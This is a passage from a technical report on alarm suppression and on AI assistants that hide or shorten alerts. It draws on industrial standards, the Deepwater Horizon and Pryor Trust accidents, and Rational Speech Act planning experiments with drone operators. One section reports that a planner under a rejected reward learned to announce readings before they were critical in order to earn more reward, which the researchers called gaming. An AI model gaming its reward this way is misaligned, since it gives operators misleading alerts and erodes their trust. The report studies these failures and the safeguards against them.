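The industrial standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 recognise three forms of suppression, which SA Instrumentation & Control describes as suppression by design, shelving and taking an alarm out of service.

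Suppression by design hides alarms according to the state of the plant, as with the rule that hides low-flow alarms while both feed pumps are off. Such a rule works only if the system detects that state correctly. If a faulty signal shows both pumps as off while one is running, the system will hide a low-flow alarm that the operator needs.

Products also differ in what they mean by suppression. In WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a manual for control room software, "suppression by design" prevents the system from generating the alert. In this report's terms, that is closer to filtering out, because there may be no alert to recall. In Elipse Software's *Alarm Suppression*, the system continues to count suppressed alarms, and if the fault is still present when the reason for suppression ends, it raises the alarm then. It stamps the alarm with the time of its return, so an operator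 using that time to work out the order of events could mistake an early symptom for a late one. An assistant should therefore show both when the fault began and when the alarm returned.

Shelving is temporary suppression that an operator starts by hand. It suits an alarm that keeps sounding because of a known problem, such as a faulty sensor awaiting repair. exida, an engineering consultancy, notes that both standards now require control systems to offer it. In WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving*, the operator right-clicks an alert to shelve it and can enter a reason. The alert moves to a separate panel that shows the reason, the time left and the operator's name. It returns to the main list when the timer runs out or someone restores it.

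A time limit on shelving an alarm is of little use if operators can keep extending it. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* describes a system that counts the maximum period from when the operator first shelved the alarm. With a one-hour limit, an alarm shelved at 10:00 must return by 11:00, even if the operator asks for more time at 10:45.

Staff usually take an alarm out of service for maintenance. The main danger is that they forget to restore it afterwards. IEC expects each site to set out its shelving and response procedures in a written alarm philosophy, which should also make clear who checks for forgotten alarms.

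### Why aircraft hold back alerts during take-off

Many airliners inhibit less urgent alerts during take-off. A pilot who sees a minor caution at high speed might try to stop, and stopping late in the take-off run can be more dangerous than flying with the fault. Inhibition typically begins at about 80 knots and ends some time after lift-off. Alerts about faults serious enough to justify stopping still reach the crew while the aircraft has room to stop.

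This is a form of deferral, since the alert appears later if the fault persists. It works well because take-off is short and has a clear beginning and end that the aircraft can detect from its speed and height. Designers can also decide in advance which faults would justify stopping the take-off. A plant upset may last for hours, and nobody knows at the start when it will end or which alarms will matter. An assistant that copied take-off inhibition in a control room would therefore need a strict time limit on holding back alerts.

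### Accidents with disabled alarms

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that some gas detectors were bypassed or not working at the time. The rig's chief electronics technician said it was standard practice to set certain detectors to "inhibited". In this mode, they still reported gas to a control panel but sounded no alarm, so that false alarms would not wake sleeping crew.

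The Coast Guard listed the bypassed gas alarms among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, but the crew there had no training or procedure that told them when to shut down the engines, and nobody did. A shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine room area.

The crew had also bypassed a system that should have cut off electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed. The bypass was meant to be temporary but had no time limit, and the chief electrician had heard that the system had "been in bypass for five years".

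A second case shows that operators may turn off every alarm when a system makes it hard to hide only the useless ones. In January 2018 a gas well blew out in Oklahoma and killed five workers. Both the day driller and the night driller had turned off the entire alarm system, which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigation report, *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9*, names as one of the key issues. According to findings quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB*, this contributed to their missing critical signs of the blowout. The investigators thought the drillers had probably turned the system off because it was poorly suited to the different stages of drilling and would have sounded too many non-critical alarms in the preceding 14 hours.

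Turning the alarms back on might not have saved the crew. CSB's *Status Change Summary Pason Systems (Pryor Trust R15) C AAA* concludes that most of the alarms in the hours before the blowout would have been irrelevant to detecting it. CSB (2019) found that the direct cause was the failure of two barriers meant to prevent a blowout. CSB asked the two main suppliers of drilling data systems to provide different preset alarms for different operations. The drilling contractors' association has since published guidance on alarms that change with the operation, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary IADC (Pryor Trust R14) C ERA*.

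As the drillers' choice suggests, people may switch off all the alarms if they become unbearable, so an assistant that hides nothing may not be the safest.

### Safeguards for an AI assistant

An AI assistant that decides during an upset what to hide needs stronger safeguards than shelving or suppression by design. When an operator shelves an alarm, at least one person in the control room knows about it, and when engineers suppress an alarm by design, they can review the rule beforehand. If an assistant makes a new decision in the middle of an alarm flood, it may be one that nobody has reviewed and nobody in the room knows about.

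The experiments above did not test these safeguards one by one, so most of them rest on engineering judgement.

| Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of alarms the assistant may never suppress | Partly evidence: 8 of 12 operators in the 2000 experiment liked a few key alarms on fixed tiles best. The choice of alarms is judgement. |
| A visible count of hidden alarms | Judgement |
| Recall in one step | Partly evidence: operators wanted access to removed alarms but gave up scrolling when busy. Nobody measured the effect on safety. |
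| Automatic return when conditions change | Judgement, supported by the long-forgotten bypass on Deepwater Horizon |
| A log of every alarm hidden | Judgement |
| Unprocessed alarms if the assistant fails | Judgement |

**The fixed list.** The Energy Institute points out that some alarms have no automatic shutdown to back them up, so the operator's response is the last line of defence. These alarms belong on the list, along with fire and gas alarms in places where people work or sleep. At Milford Haven, a high level in the flare drum would have been a good candidate. The list must stay short, or it will cause an alarm flood itself. If a sensor on the list keeps giving false alarms, the assistant can combine the repeats into one line and request a repair, but it should keep that line on the screen.

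A count of hidden alerts is more useful when it is broken down, as in "84 hidden, 3 high priority, 61 from the crude unit". If a normal shutdown of that unit hides about 40 alarms, the operator has reason to check why 61 are hidden. The display should also show which suppression rules are active. In the 2000 experiment, operators did not want individuals to change the amount of processing during a disturbance, because a colleague might not realise that the setting had changed. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving API reference* already includes counts of shelved and suppressed alerts for a dashboard. The FAA's rule on crew alerts requires a clear indication when a pilot has suppressed an alert that keeps going off because of a fault in the alerting system.

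One key or click should bring up the hidden alarms for the equipment the operator is looking at, in the order they occurred. Retrieving them takes effort even in a good system. When the rules in the 2000 experiment removed about 75% of alarms, operators rated their workload at 41 out of 100 with suppression and 37 with the separate screen. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to make retrieval quick.

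The assistant should record why it hid each alarm and bring the alarm back when that reason no longer applies. For example, if it hid a low-flow alarm because the standby pump was off, it should restore the alarm a few seconds after the operator starts the pump, once the flow has had time to build up. It should also return an alarm if the reading gets much worse or a time limit expires. Returning many alarms at once could start a new flood. If an assistant hides 30 alarms when a unit shuts down and 12 are still active when the unit restarts, all 12 could reappear within a second. The assistant should show the urgent ones immediately and group the rest, with their original times.

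Each log entry for a hidden alarm needs the alarm, the time, the reason for hiding it, the rule or model version responsible, and the time it returned or the operator recalled it. After an upset, engineers can use the log to look for hidden alarms that would have helped. They can also see what was on the operator's screen at each moment, which makes it harder to blame the operator for missing an alarm that the assistant had hidden.

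**Failure of the assistant.** The basic alarm system should keep running independently, so that it can take over if the assistant stops. The assistant could send it a signal every few seconds, and the basic system would show the unprocessed alarms if the signal failed to arrive. This check would not catch an assistant that is still running but losing alarms, so a simple separate program should also compare the totals:

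alarms received = alarms shown + alarms hidden or merged + alarms waiting

If the system has received 275 alarms and the assistant can account for only 270, the missing five should go straight to the screen.

An assistant can also fail by being too slow. Suppose a language model processes alarms one at a time, taking ten seconds for each. At the rate seen at Milford Haven, it would have processed 66 of the 275 alarms by the time of the explosion, leaving 209 in the queue. Any alarm that waits longer than a few seconds should therefore bypass the assistant, and alarms on the fixed list should never wait for it.

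Switching to unprocessed alarms during a flood could overwhelm the operator. The fallback display should keep the fixed list in its usual place and use the priorities engineers set in advance, both of which work without the assistant. Operators should practise the switch in a simulator, since the assistant may well fail when the alarm rate is highest.

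## How can an assistant decide what to leave unsaid?

An assistant can also save time by leaving words out of the alerts it sends. People often do this in conversation. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* cites experiments in which speakers retold a story in fewer words to listeners who had seen the same video clip. But speakers sometimes rely on information that only they have, according to *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*. An assistant could make the same mistake, so before it shortens an alert, it needs an estimate of what the operator currently knows or expects, called an awareness model.

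Shortening helps most with spoken alerts, because each second of speech delays the next alert. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, used recorded alerts in an experiment on drone monitoring. A full alert such as "drone 3, battery low" lasted 2.8 seconds on average, and a shortened one such as "battery low" lasted 1.7. Reading out the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken 13 minutes at the longer length, two more than the operators had, and just under eight at the shorter.

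### What is a message worth?

An assistant can decide whether to speak by estimating how much the outcome would improve if the listener heard the message. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, give an example with two agents that gather information. The first agent can see two observation points, worth 2 and 4. The second agent is closer to the better point, but trees probably block its view of that point.

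If the first agent stays silent, its best plan is to go to the better point itself, which has an expected value of 2 after accounting for travel. If it tells the second agent about that point, the second agent will go there and the first can take the other, for a value of 5, so the message is worth 3. A message about the temperature of a distant star would be worth nothing, because it would change neither agent's plans. An agent should stay silent if no message brings a gain.

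The same reasoning can decide what to put on a screen. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper first presented in 1995, describe software for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from NASA's Mission Control. The net value of showing an extra piece of information is

value of the action chosen with it − value of the action chosen without it

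To decide whether to show a piece of information, the software compares the action the engineer would take after seeing it with the action they would take without it. It estimates the value of both using all the data it has, including data the engineer can't see, and accounts for the time the engineer spends reading. Suppose an extra graph would lead the engineer to switch from an action worth 60 to one worth 90, but the delay from reading it would reduce the second action's value to 80. Showing the graph is then worth 20. If the engineer would choose the same action anyway, the graph would only cause delay, so the software should not show it.

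For less experienced operators, the software also needs a model of what they believe. Expert trainers built such models by taking a full diagram of causes and effects in the engines and removing the connections a trainee would not know about. Horvitz and Barry thought this version was promising for training, though it takes more work to build. Only experts made real-time decisions about the Shuttle, so for live monitoring they preferred the simpler calculation, which assumes the operator is an expert.

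Neither method deals with shortened messages, which the listener may misunderstand. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also count only a message's immediate effects, so their calculation cannot show that a long alert now will delay a more important one later.

### The Rational Speech Act framework

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a mathematical account of how speakers choose their words and how listeners interpret them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that a listener considers why the speaker chose those words, and a speaker predicts how the listener will interpret them.

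Suppose an assistant monitors four drones and drone 3's battery is low. It can say "drone 3, battery low", "battery low" or "drone 3", or it can just beep. The version of RSA used for alerts starts with a literal speaker, who picks at random from the messages that could refer to the problem. If u is a message and p is a problem, the probability that this speaker chooses u is

S₀(u | p) = 1 / (number of messages that can refer to p)

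or zero if u cannot refer to p. Here each of the four messages has a probability of 0.25.

The listener hears the message and uses Bayes' rule to work out which problem the speaker meant:

L₁(p | u) = S₀(u | p) × P(p) / [sum of S₀(u | p′) × P(p′) over every problem p′]

P(p) is how strongly the listener expected problem p before hearing anything. If an operator gives drone 3's battery a weight of 0.7 and the other three batteries 0.1 each, then "battery low" means drone 3 with probability

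(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

For an operator with no particular expectation, the answer is 0.25.

Finally, a more sophisticated speaker anticipates this listener. It scores each message by how likely the listener is to understand it, minus a cost C(u) for its length:

score of u = log L₁(p | u) − C(u)

Suppose the penalty is 1.5 for the full alert and 1.0 for "battery low". The full alert is unambiguous, so it scores −1.5 with either operator. "Battery low" scores −1.36 with the operator who expects drone 3 to fail and −2.39 with the one who has no expectation. The speaker should therefore use the short alert with the first operator and the full alert with the second.

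In the standard form of RSA, the listener also assumes that the speaker tries to be informative. Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, one of which the speaker must identify with a single word. A listener who hears "blue" can reason that the speaker would probably have said "circle" to mean the blue circle, since that word fits nothing else. The model therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60%. The simpler listener in the drone example would give each blue object 50%.

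People may not do this extra reasoning very often. Frank and Goodman reported in 2012 that RSA's predictions correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with people's choices in games like this one. However, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that the reasoning could identify the intended object in only about 17% of the trials. In their three new experiments, RSA predicted listeners' choices no better than a model that used only the meaning of the word and what listeners expected beforehand. The drone listener uses the same two things, so its simplicity is probably not a serious weakness. But the games were untimed web tasks, so they are weak evidence about an operator in a crisis.

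### A planner that looks ahead

*Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to a situation that changes while the assistant is speaking. A simulated operator watches four drones, each with six readings: battery, wind speed, rotor, altitude, distance and whether it is in a no-fly zone. The 24 readings change over seven time steps. A reading is critical when it enters a preset danger range, such as a battery at 15% or less.

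The assistant has a lexicon, a fixed list of messages with the readings each could refer to and the time each takes. A full alert takes three time steps, a short alert takes two, and a beep takes one. The assistant can also stay silent. It can't start a message while another is playing, so the planner needs no separate penalty for length.

For each possible message, the planner predicts how the operator's beliefs would change:

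1. It uses the listener formula to work out how likely the operator is to connect the message with each reading. It treats this probability as the share of attention, a, that the reading receives.
2. It updates the operator's belief in each possible value of that reading: new belief = a × truth + (1 − a) × old belief. "Truth" is 1 for the actual value and 0 for any other.
3. It adds up the operator's belief in the true value of every reading that is critical at that step. This total is the reward.

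The planner repeats the calculation for all seven steps, carrying the beliefs from each step into the next, and chooses the sequence of messages with the highest total reward.

Suppose two operators hear "battery low" when drone 3's battery is failing, and both start with a belief of 0.2 in the true reading. The operator who expected drone 3 to fail gives it 0.7 of their attention and ends with a belief of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The other, who had no expectation, gives it 0.25 and ends with 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. A full alert would raise both beliefs to 1 but take an extra step.

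Whether that step matters depends on what happens next. Suppose drone 2's rotor stops at step 3, neither operator expects it, and the planner has five steps in all. Belief in the truth about the rotor also starts at 0.2. The planner changes beliefs at the step when a message starts. The table shows the total reward for two plans, assuming the battery reading stays the same.

| Plan | Operator who expects drone 3's battery to fail | Operator with no expectation |
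|---|---|---|
| "Drone 3, battery low", then "rotor off" | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| "Battery low", then "drone 2, rotor off" | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The first plan scores 5 for the battery and 1 for the rotor, because the rotor alert starts late and is ambiguous. The second plan scores 3 for the rotor because the full alert starts as soon as the rotor stops. Its battery score is 3.8 with the first operator and 2 with the second. The planner would therefore shorten the battery alert for the first operator and give it in full to the second.

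The example assumes that listeners divide their attention among the possible meanings of an alert according to how likely they think each one is. A real person who is 70% sure that an alert means drone 3 will probably look straight at drone 3, and may check the others if its battery is fine. They may also understand the alert but be too busy to look. Das and colleagues considered giving all the attention to the most likely meaning, but rejected this after reviewing 12 trials because the simulated operator then learned nothing about the other things an ambiguous message could mean.

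### Four problems in seven steps

In one of the paper's scenarios, four problems start one after another. The operator expects the first two, drone 2's distance and drone 3's altitude, but not the other two. The table compares the full planner with a simpler version that chooses one message at a time and assumes every operator has the same expectations.

| Step | Reading that becomes critical | Simpler version | Full planner |
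|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Silence | Silence |
| 2 | Drone 2, distance | "Drone 2 distance" | Beep |
| 3 | Drone 3, altitude | (still speaking) | "Altitude" |
| 4 | Drone 3, distance | (still speaking) | (still speaking) |
| 5 | Drone 4, no-fly zone | "Drone 3 altitude" | "Drone 3 distance" |
| 6–7 | None | (still speaking) | (still speaking) |
| **Total reward** | | **9.65** | **12.29** |

The simpler version takes six steps to describe the two problems the operator already expects. The full planner covers those with a beep and a single word, which takes three steps and leaves time for a full alert about drone 3's distance. A version that plans ahead but has no awareness model also uses long alerts and covers only two problems, so planning ahead is not enough by itself in this scenario.

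Even the full planner leaves out drone 4's no-fly zone, which the operator did not expect either. An operator who assumed that silence meant safety would therefore be wrong about that drone. Shortening alerts made room for one more problem, but the assistant still had to leave something out. The reward of 12.29 is about two-thirds of the highest possible reward, which is 18 if all four readings stay critical to the end.

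The awareness model can also change which problem comes first. In another scenario, three readings become critical at once, two on drone 1 and one on drone 3. The simpler version announces both problems on drone 1 and then beeps. The full planner announces drone 3's altitude first, then drone 1's battery, and then stays silent, which raises the reward from 8.98 to 13.47. It uses no shortened messages, so the whole gain comes from choosing different problems to announce.

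### What the simulations found

Das and colleagues ran four versions of the planner on 800 simulated trials, with the awareness model and the ability to plan ahead each switched on or off. Each trial had two, three or four critical readings, with up to three steps between one and the next. The operator had a 10%, 25%, 50% or 80% chance of starting with a correct belief about a critical reading.

*Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports a regression on total reward in which planning ahead added 0.31, the awareness model added 0.22, and using the two together added a further 0.05. The combined planner had the largest advantage when there were many critical readings or when they became critical close together, as in an alert flood. With few problems, the assistant has time to announce each one in full. The awareness model helped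 most when operators began well informed, because the assistant could then leave more out.

The full planner was also the quickest to mention problems the operator did not know about. It was the only version that clearly put these ahead of problems the operator already expected, though the preference was modest, at between 2% and 13% of the combined delay. The version with an awareness model but no planning did not differ significantly from the full planner.

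The full planner was almost certain to score highest in these simulations because it searched every permitted sequence for the highest reward, using the same model of the operator that the researchers used to calculate that reward. The simulations are therefore useful mainly for showing when planning and awareness matter most. They can't show that a real operator would notice more problems, which Das, Demberg and Feit later tested with people. Das and colleagues also chose the published scenarios to illustrate the full planner's advantages, so the gains in those scenarios may be larger than usual.

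Checking every sequence takes a lot of computing. With a lexicon of 24 full alerts, ten short ones (one for each drone and each type of reading), a beep and silence, there are about 42,000 ways to fill seven steps, and each further step multiplies the total by about five. The researchers ran around 40 jobs at a time, each with at least 30 processor cores and 640 gigabytes of memory, and recorded the operator's predicted beliefs for every sequence. They suggest that a working system could sample promising sequences instead.

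### Warnings before a reading turns critical

In some crowded scenarios, the full planner starts to speak before any reading is critical. In one, four readings all become critical at step 3. The simpler version stays silent for two steps and then has time to announce only one of them in full. The full planner announces drone 4's altitude at step 1, while the altitude is still approaching its limit. It then has time to announce drone 3's no-fly zone in full at step 4 and finish with a beep. The full planner earns a reward of 11.24, compared with 5.29 for the simpler version.

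An anticipatory alert like this uses time that would otherwise be wasted. It also changes what the operator expects, which can make a later beep easier to interpret. A refinery assistant could similarly mention a rising drum level while the control room is still quiet.

But an early alert may be untrue when the operator hears it. Das and colleagues had this problem with a different reward, based on how much each message changed the operator's beliefs. The planner learned to announce readings before they were critical to earn a larger reward later. They called this gaming and rejected that reward, partly because it could damage operators' trust. The reward they chose counts only beliefs about readings that are already critical, yet it still led to early alerts in the crowded scenario.

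The planner uses "drone 4 altitude" both when the reading has crossed its limit and when it is only close, so the operator cannot tell which is meant. In the second case, "drone 4 altitude nearing limit" would be clearer, but it might take longer to say.

The simulations also make early alerts look safer than they are. The planner was given in advance which readings would become critical, so it never warned about one that then recovered. In a real plant, some would recover, and those warnings would be false alarms. Das and colleagues say anticipatory alerts would presumably reduce alarm fatigue, but they could make it worse if many were false.

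### What the planner has to know

The planner receives an exact description of the operator's initial beliefs. A real assistant would have to estimate these, perhaps from eye movements or recent actions, and would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it estimates that the operator expects drone 3's battery to fail, when the operator actually gives drone 1's battery a weight of 0.7 and drone 3's only 0.1. After the alert "battery low", the operator's belief in the truth about drone 3 rises only to 0.28. The plan with this short alert then scores 4.4, compared with 6.0 for the plan with the full battery alert.

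In this example, a correct estimate gains 0.8 and a wrong one loses 1.6, so the assistant should shorten the battery alert only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its estimate. The hardest case is an operator with a firm but mistaken belief. At Milford Haven, "level high, outlet blocked" would have been a poor alert for someone who believed that the debutaniser's outlet valve was open, because they might have looked for the blockage elsewhere.

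The planner also has every reading for all seven steps in advance. In the five-step example, it shortened the battery alert to leave time for a rotor failure that had not happened yet. If the failure were uncertain, the short alert would be worthwhile only if the failure were more than 60% likely. That threshold falls to about 38% if the assistant can use the spare time to repeat the battery alert in full when the rotor keeps working. An assistant that can't predict the next fault should therefore be ready to follow a short alert with a longer one.

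Someone also has to write the lexicon by hand, including everything each short message could mean. This is manageable for 24 readings, but the nuclear simulator described earlier had about 1,400 alarms, and in a plant of that size "level high" might refer to dozens of vessels. Das and colleagues suggest combining the planner with language models, which could supply the wording while the planner determines how much to say.

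The planner classes each reading as critical or not, but doesn't rank critical readings by how serious they are. A stopped rotor counts for no more than a slowly draining battery, even though it may cause a crash sooner. Multiplying each belief by the harm at stake would be a simple improvement, but people would then have to agree on the weights, as they do for alarm priorities.

Another group at the same university is working on a system that uses such weights without assuming that future events are known. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used trial and error with a simulated operator to train software that highlights drone readings on a screen. A model of eye movements predicts which reading the operator will look at next, and the simulation then updates the operator's knowledge of that reading. The software loses points when the operator's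 beliefs are wrong, and errors about a rotor count 100 times as much as errors about distance. It also loses points for each highlight, so that it doesn't highlight everything.

In one simulated case, a drone faced dangerous winds just as its stopped rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at both readings, even though the wind was still dangerous. A rule that highlighted every critical reading for five seconds might have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily. But the software also missed some situations where a highlight would probably have helped. Its choices depend heavily on the model that simulates the operator's eye movements, because it learns not to highlight a reading if that model predicts the operator won't look at it anyway. Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the software with real operators.

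## Do people understand alerts that leave things out?

The planner's simulated operator always interpreted short alerts as the model predicted. A real operator might not work out which drone "battery low" refers to, or might think the missing number is a mistake. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das and colleagues tested the planner on 114 people recruited online. They describe this as the first test of such alerts on people whose task keeps changing while the assistant speaks.

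### Four drones and 24 numbers

Each participant watched a grid of numbers showing the same 24 drone readings as the simulated operator saw. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click any that entered a danger range. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, and three or four readings turned critical in that time. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding a spoken alert.

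A briefing before each scene listed some of the problems to come, about 75% of them in ten scenes and about 30% in the other ten. Participants marked which readings they expected to turn critical, and after the scene they marked from memory which ones had.

The planner assisted 58 participants. The other 56 had a baseline assistant that named each problem in full, in the order the problems began, until too little time remained for another full alert. It filled any spare moment with a beep. Both assistants had the same seven time steps per scene.

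In one scene, the briefing covered drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed and drone 4's altitude, but not drone 3's distance. The baseline had time for full alerts about the battery and the wind speed, both of which participants already expected. The planner gave the short alerts "battery" and "altitude", with a full alert about drone 3's distance between them.

| Result | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
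| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The overall gain of 7.3 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Participants with the planner were also better at telling real problems from harmless readings, so the gain did not come simply from clicking more often. After a 30% briefing, they typically caught problems about half a second sooner than the baseline group. After a 75% briefing, neither the gain in problems caught nor the difference in speed was statistically significant.

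Participants did not find the planner's alerts more demanding or frustrating. One enjoyed working out the answers, though another wrote that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

### How well did people fill the gaps?

Participants clicked a problem the alert could refer to 95.3% of the time after a short alert, compared with 97.9% after a full one. Short alerts saved about 1.1 seconds of speech, but participants took 0.6 seconds longer to click once the alert ended, because they had to work out what the assistant had left out. Measured from the start of the alert, they still clicked about 0.5 seconds sooner.

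The 95.3% figure is based on a lenient measure, which counts an alert as understood if the participant clicked any one of the problems it could mean. Participants caught a smaller share of the individual problems, and that share fell as the alert covered more of them.

| Alert | Share of the problems it could refer to that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Full | 97.3% |
| Short, one matching problem | 88.8% |
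| Short, two matching problems | 82.4% |
| Short, three matching problems | 72.7% |

Even when only one problem matched the alert, participants were about four times as likely to miss it after a short alert (11.2%) as after a full one (2.7%). But when a short alert matched two problems, it led participants to an average of 1.65 problems, while a full alert can point to only one.

Participants could also have understood many of the short alerts without remembering the briefing. After "Battery low", a participant has only four of the 24 numbers to check and can click the low one. Das and colleagues calculated that random choices among the readings an alert could mean would be right 29.0% of the time. Participants' first clicks were right 92.7% of the time, and some of that difference must come from reading the screen.

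Prior knowledge did help. Among the readings a short alert could mean, the odds that a participant clicked one first were 58% higher for each step up in their earlier expectation (from "no" to "maybe", or "maybe" to "yes"), after allowing for the number on display. But in a large plant, the screen would narrow the search much less, and the operator would depend more on memory.

### Where did the gain come from?

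The planner and the baseline used their speaking time on different problems. The planner's alerts covered 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3% for the baseline. For problems in the briefing, the planner covered 55.4% and the baseline 75.0%. About a quarter of the baseline's full alerts named something the participant had already clicked, compared with 6.2% of the planner's.

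The planner also left time for late problems, covering 83.2% of those that began at the fourth or fifth step, while the baseline covered none. Participants caught 89.5% of these late problems with the planner and 47.3% with the baseline.

Brevity probably explains less of the gain than the paper's title suggests. The gain was concentrated in the scenes with 30% briefings, where the planner gave 17 of its 23 spoken alerts in full. In seven of those ten scenes, it shortened nothing and gave two full alerts, as the baseline did, but chose different problems. In one of these seven, the briefing mentioned only drone 1's battery, which failed first. The baseline named the battery and then drone 2's no-fly zone, which left no time to name drone 2's distance. The planner skipped the battery and named both of drone 2's problems.

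Readers can use the published schedules to work out what a much simpler assistant would have covered. Like the baseline, this assistant would name problems in full and in the order they began, but it would stay silent until the problems missing from the briefing had begun, and then name those first. Across the 20 scenes, the briefings left out 34 problems.

| Assistant | Problems missing from the briefing that it covered |
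|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 of 34 |
| Simple rule: full alerts, only for problems missing from the briefing | 29 of 34 |
| Planner | 32 of 34 |

The simple rule would have made up most of the difference without short alerts or planning ahead, though it would still have required information about what the operator knew. Nobody has tested this rule on people, and coverage alone does not show how many problems operators would have caught. The rule also gives operators less information about expected problems, which is safe only if they remember to look for them.

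Das and colleagues acknowledge that selection, timing and brevity varied together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A fairer test of brevity would compare the planner with a version that chooses problems the same way but always names them in full.

The planner also knew in advance when every problem would begin, as in the simulations. Judging by the simple rule, an assistant without this foresight might still provide much of the benefit, but only if it sometimes stays silent about known problems in case a new one begins.

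### Why did the simulations get it wrong?

In the simulations, the awareness model had helped well-informed operators most, and Das and colleagues registered a similar prediction before the experiment. But the model instead helped people who had received the shorter briefings.

One likely reason is that the assistant had more to tell them. The 30% briefings left out 25 of 35 problems, while the 75% briefings left out nine. Well-briefed participants already caught 82.4% with the baseline, so they had less room to improve.

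The simulated operator also learned almost entirely from alerts, whereas a real person who expects drone 3's battery to fail can watch the battery reading and catch the problem without one. The comparison changed too, because even the simplest version of the planner in the simulations chose the alert with the greatest immediate benefit, while the baseline in the experiment presented alerts in order of onset.

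The difference between the well-briefed and poorly briefed scenes may also partly reflect the scenes themselves. Everyone got the same briefing for a given scene, so the ten well-briefed scenes contained different problems from the ten poorly briefed ones. Comparisons between assistants within each set are still sound. A follow-up could test whether the scenes mattered by swapping which ones are well briefed.

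### Catching a problem without remembering it

Das and colleagues also expected the planner to leave people with a more accurate picture of each scene, but overall it made no statistically significant difference. The average error in participants' beliefs afterwards was 0.020 lower with the planner, on a scale where zero is perfect (95% confidence interval: 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher).

Two participants' comments suggest why. One said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Another said the task was so demanding that they were not committing things to memory. The experiment cannot show whether people never formed a full picture or formed one and then forgot it. Das and colleagues suggest asking about the same problem twice, immediately after the click and again at the end of the scene.

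When a drone is about to crash, it may only matter that the operator clicks correctly. But an operator who catches four faults and cannot say afterwards which they were will give a poor handover to the next shift. An assistant could keep a written list of the alerts it spoke, including the details it left out, for the operator to read when there are fewer alerts to deal with.

### When is it safe to leave a detail out?

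The researchers wrote the briefings and gave the planner the same information, so its estimate of each participant's knowledge had to be right, at least about what they had been told. A real assistant's estimate could be wrong even about that.

Let q be the probability that the operator already knows a detail, L the loss if the assistant omits it and the operator does not know it, and G the value of the time saved. Leaving the detail out always gains G, but with probability 1 − q it also loses L. The assistant should therefore omit the detail only if

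(1 − q) × L < G

Suppose a drone's rotor has stopped and the assistant is 95% sure that the operator knows which drone it is. A misunderstanding would do 100 units of harm, and a shorter alert would save time worth 3 units. The expected harm from shortening the alert is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is more than 3, so the assistant should give the alert in full.

Rearranging the rule gives the confidence the assistant needs, which is q > 1 − G/L.

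| Situation | L | G | Confidence needed to omit the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly draining battery, other alerts waiting | 10 | 3 | More than 70% |
| Stopped rotor, other alerts waiting | 100 | 3 | More than 97% |
| Stopped rotor, very urgent alert waiting | 100 | 20 | More than 80% |
| Stopped rotor, nothing else waiting | 100 | 0 | Never omit it |

The last row shows why an assistant should use full alerts in quiet periods, since saving a second helps only if the operator or the assistant has a use for it.

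The earlier drone example, in which the assistant had to be more than two-thirds sure, follows the same rule with G at 0.8 and L at 2.4. The requirement was low because the planner's reward included only a small loss for a missed battery. In real use, missing a fault can do far more harm than an extra second of speech.

The experiment gives a rough estimate of the risk that remains when the assistant is right about what it told the operator. The share of problems that participants missed was 8.5 percentage points higher after a short alert with one possible target than after a full alert. If 0.085 replaces 1 − q and the time saved is worth 3, the short alert is better only when the harm from a miss is less than about 35 in the same units. This threshold is only a guide, because the planner chose which alerts to shorten and the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty.

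A quick correction can reduce L, the loss from a misunderstanding. Suppose the assistant repeats the alert in full if the operator does not respond within a few seconds, and this cuts L from 100 to 20, including the time the repeat takes. At 95% confidence the expected loss is then 1, so the short alert is worthwhile. This works only if the assistant can tell whether the operator has responded to the right problem, and if there is still time to act.

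The estimate of q also has to be accurate. Suppose the assistant omits a detail whenever it calculates q as 98%, but operators know the detail in only 93% of those cases. The calculated gain is 1 unit per omission, but the actual result is an average loss of 4 units. To have reasonable evidence that q is above 97%, testers would need about 100 cases in a row in which the operator knew the detail, because if the true rate were exactly 97%, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time.

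### How could an assistant tell what the operator knows?

Eye tracking is one option. Klößner and colleagues trained their highlighting software with a simulated operator that starts out knowing every value. After that, it knows only the last value it saw for each reading, which goes out of date as the real value changes.

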